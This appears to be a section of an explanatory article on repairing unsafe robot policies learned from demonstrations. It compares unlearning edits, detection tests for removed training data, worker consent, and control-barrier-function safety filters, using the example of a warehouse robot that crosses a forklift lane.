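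A crude edit can remove a violation but also damage the robot's other skills. One such edit, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by making the policy worse at predicting the unwanted actions. In *VLA-Forget*, Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) compared it with their own method, which edits selected parts of a vision-language-action model and protects its other skills. Both methods reduced the rate of safety violations to 5%, but the robot completed 78% of its tasks after the selective edit and only 40% after gradient ascent.

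Some of the suppressed behaviour returned when the researchers compressed the model, which companies often do to run models on cheaper hardware. At the strongest compression, the violation rate rose to 8% for the selective edit and 16% for gradient ascent. Whoever deploys the robot should therefore test the compressed version that will control it.

### Repaired, but still detectable

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, asked what an edit removes. They recorded 130 demonstrations of a robot arm carrying a cup to a target. In 30 of them, the operator consistently released the cup in the wrong place, so that it toppled. They then treated those 30 as recordings they had been asked to remove.

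The researchers tried several remedies on two kinds of policy: ACT, which they trained from scratch, and π0.5, a much larger pretrained model. One remedy, the redirecting edit, is the same type of method as MoRE. At the moments when the bad demonstrations began to go wrong, it trained the policy towards what the good ones did in similar situations. The researchers tested each policy in 20 trials, using the same 20 cup positions, and scored the videos without knowing which policy each one showed.

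| Remedy | ACT successes out of 20 | π0.5 successes out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 |
| Gradient ascent on the 30 bad demonstrations | 7 | 8 |
| Extra training on the 100 good demonstrations | 9 | 18 |
| Redirecting edit | 18 | 17 |
| Retraining without the 30 | 20 | 19 |

For ACT, the redirecting edit did almost as well as retraining, succeeding 18 times out of 20 compared with 20 out of 20. The difference could easily be chance, but the edit's result is also compatible with a true success rate of only 70%.

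Task success doesn't establish that the edited policy acts like a retrained one. To check this, Li and colleagues compared the actions the two would take in the same situations. Even policies trained on identical data differ slightly, so they used the difference between independently retrained policies as a baseline. At the points where the bad demonstrations began to go wrong, the edit had closed only about a quarter of the gap between the original ACT policy and that baseline.

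The researchers separately tested whether someone could still detect that a policy had learned from the 30 demonstrations. Policies usually predict their training data better than new data, so the test compared each policy's errors on the 30 with its errors on ten similar demonstrations never used in its training. A score of 1 means the test separates the two groups perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Retrained ACT policies averaged 0.639 rather than 0.5, apparently because the groups were so small. The edited policy that succeeded 18 times scored 1.000, the same as the unedited policy.

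The traces survived because the edit mainly affected the short stretch where the mistake begins, which makes up 8.6% of the bad recordings. In that stretch, the policy's errors rose to about the level of a retrained policy's. The errors barely changed near the end of the recordings, which the test also counts because it averages over the whole recording.

After 300 steps of gradient ascent on one ACT policy, by contrast, the test no longer picked out the 30 demonstrations, but the policy's actions had moved further from those of a retrained policy. Its errors on the 30 were also 1.59 times as large as a retrained policy's, which is itself a sign of tampering. On two other ACT policies, the test still detected the demonstrations after the same procedure.

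Finally, Li and colleagues retrained ACT 19 times without the bad demonstrations and measured how unusual each policy was, using a score that combined behaviour and detectability. Every edited policy they checked was more unusual than all 19. If an edited policy were equivalent to another retrained one, it would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being the most unusual of the 20. The test can show that an edit falls short of retraining, but passing it wouldn't prove equivalence.

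The robot trials covered one task, and the researchers tested the policies one after another, so gradual changes in the equipment could have affected the results. The redirecting edit also needs bad demonstrations that start like good ones. Lane crossings probably meet this condition, because they start at the packing table, as walkway trips do.

### Safety and withdrawn consent

For safety, the robot's behaviour matters more than whether a statistical test can still identify the old crossings, because the forklift driver needs the robot to stay out of the lane. A repaired policy can also resemble a retrained one and still be unsafe, if the retrained policy crosses the lane because reviewers missed some of the footage. Deployers should also vary the test conditions. The unrepaired π0.5 policy succeeded at two of the 20 cup positions, so a test at only those two would have missed the problem.

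Detectability matters more to a worker who withdraws consent. Shoba Kirubakaran's recordings of packing aprons may contain no mistakes, and a robot trained without them might behave exactly as before. If she wanted the robot to stop depending on her work, editing its behaviour would not help. Retraining without her recordings is the most credible way to end that dependence. Passing a detection test is weaker evidence, because a damaged policy can also pass, and Li and colleagues say that passing their tests does not establish legal compliance.

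The company would also have to delete the recordings. Pathak and Krishna add that the training logs and saved policies that make accurate removal possible also contain the person's data, so the company should delete those once the removal is finished. If a vendor has sold the footage to a dozen firms, each firm would have to do the same.

### Putting a filter between the policy and the motors

A safety filter leaves the policy as it is and changes or blocks unsafe actions. Many filters use a *control barrier function*, h, which is positive or zero in safe states and negative in dangerous ones. The filter allows an action only if

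(h(next state) − h(current state)) / Δt + α(h(current state)) ≥ 0

where Δt is the time between the two states and α is an increasing function that is zero at zero. The robot may move towards danger, but only more and more slowly. For example, let h be the distance to the lane in metres and let α(h) = h. The robot can then approach at up to 3 metres a second from 3 metres away and at half a metre a second from half a metre away, and it has to stop at the line.

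An engineer usually has to write h. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method in which a neural network learns h from people. They demonstrate the task, then show the robot situations they consider nearly dangerous, for instance by moving an arm close to the robot while it stands still. While the robot works, SECURE samples several actions from the robot's policy, discards those that fail the condition above and averages the rest. If the average is unsafe, SECURE uses the nearest safe action.

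Yang and colleagues tested SECURE on a robot that cut food with a knife while a person reached into its workspace. With SECURE, the robot finished the job in nine of ten runs and never touched the person's arm. A behaviour clone finished seven runs and a standard IRL method finished eight, but both were dangerous in all ten of their runs.

SECURE assumes that every state in the task demonstrations is safe, so the 80 crossings would teach it that the lane is safe unless the company removed them first. Its other input could still be useful in the warehouse, because a forklift driver could use a parked forklift to show how close is too close. This would give the driver some influence over a robot otherwise trained only on other people's work.

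*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) checks actions that a robot copies from a single video of a person. The robot samples movements close to the person's, and networks trained in simulation estimate each one's risk of specific failures, such as a collision, excessive force or a lost grip. The robot then carries out the least risky movement. If every option looks too risky, it reverses its last movement and tries another. If that keeps failing, it goes back and grips the object differently.

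In seven household tasks, 0.6% of SafeMimic's actions were unsafe, compared with 13.4% when the robot copied the person directly and 14.2% when it explored without the checks. Direct copying never completed a whole task, while SafeMimic completed each one in at least 40% of attempts. The checks sometimes blocked harmless movements, and they covered only the kinds of failure the researchers had listed in advance. Crossing an empty forklift lane involves no collision, excessive force or lost grip, so the checks would not cover it.

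Filters can also push a robot into situations that its policy never learned to handle. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2025), a robot sorted blocks while a person took some from the same table. The robot succeeded in 43% of runs when a control barrier function steered it away from the person, and in 80% when a filter only braked it along its planned path, because braking kept it in places its training had covered.

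Braking works for a hand that will soon move away, but the forklift lane is permanent. A robot that stops at the line might wait there indefinitely, because every recording from that spot continues across. If its policy still sent it toward the lane on 80% of trips and it stayed stuck each time, about 80 of every 100 boxes would never reach the dock. Römer and colleagues designed their filter for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work.

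### Testing the repaired robot

The filter is the quickest fix to install, so the deployer could use it to keep the robot out of the lane while the robot company retrains or edits the policy. The filter should stay on afterwards in case the repair is incomplete.

An active filter can also hide a failed repair, because it keeps the robot out of the lane even if the policy still steers it there on every trip. The deployer should count how often the filter intervenes, or close the lane to forklifts and run the tests with the filter recording but not intervening. The deployer should also repeat the paired tests that exposed the habit and check that the robot can still lift large boxes and handle torn ones.

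The company needs to repeat these tests whenever it updates the policy, because new footage from the same shift will probably contain the same shortcut. If it retrains on the 20 walkway trips and later adds 100 new trips from workers under the old quota, 80 of the 120 trips will cross the lane, and a behaviour clone will again cross it two-thirds of the time.
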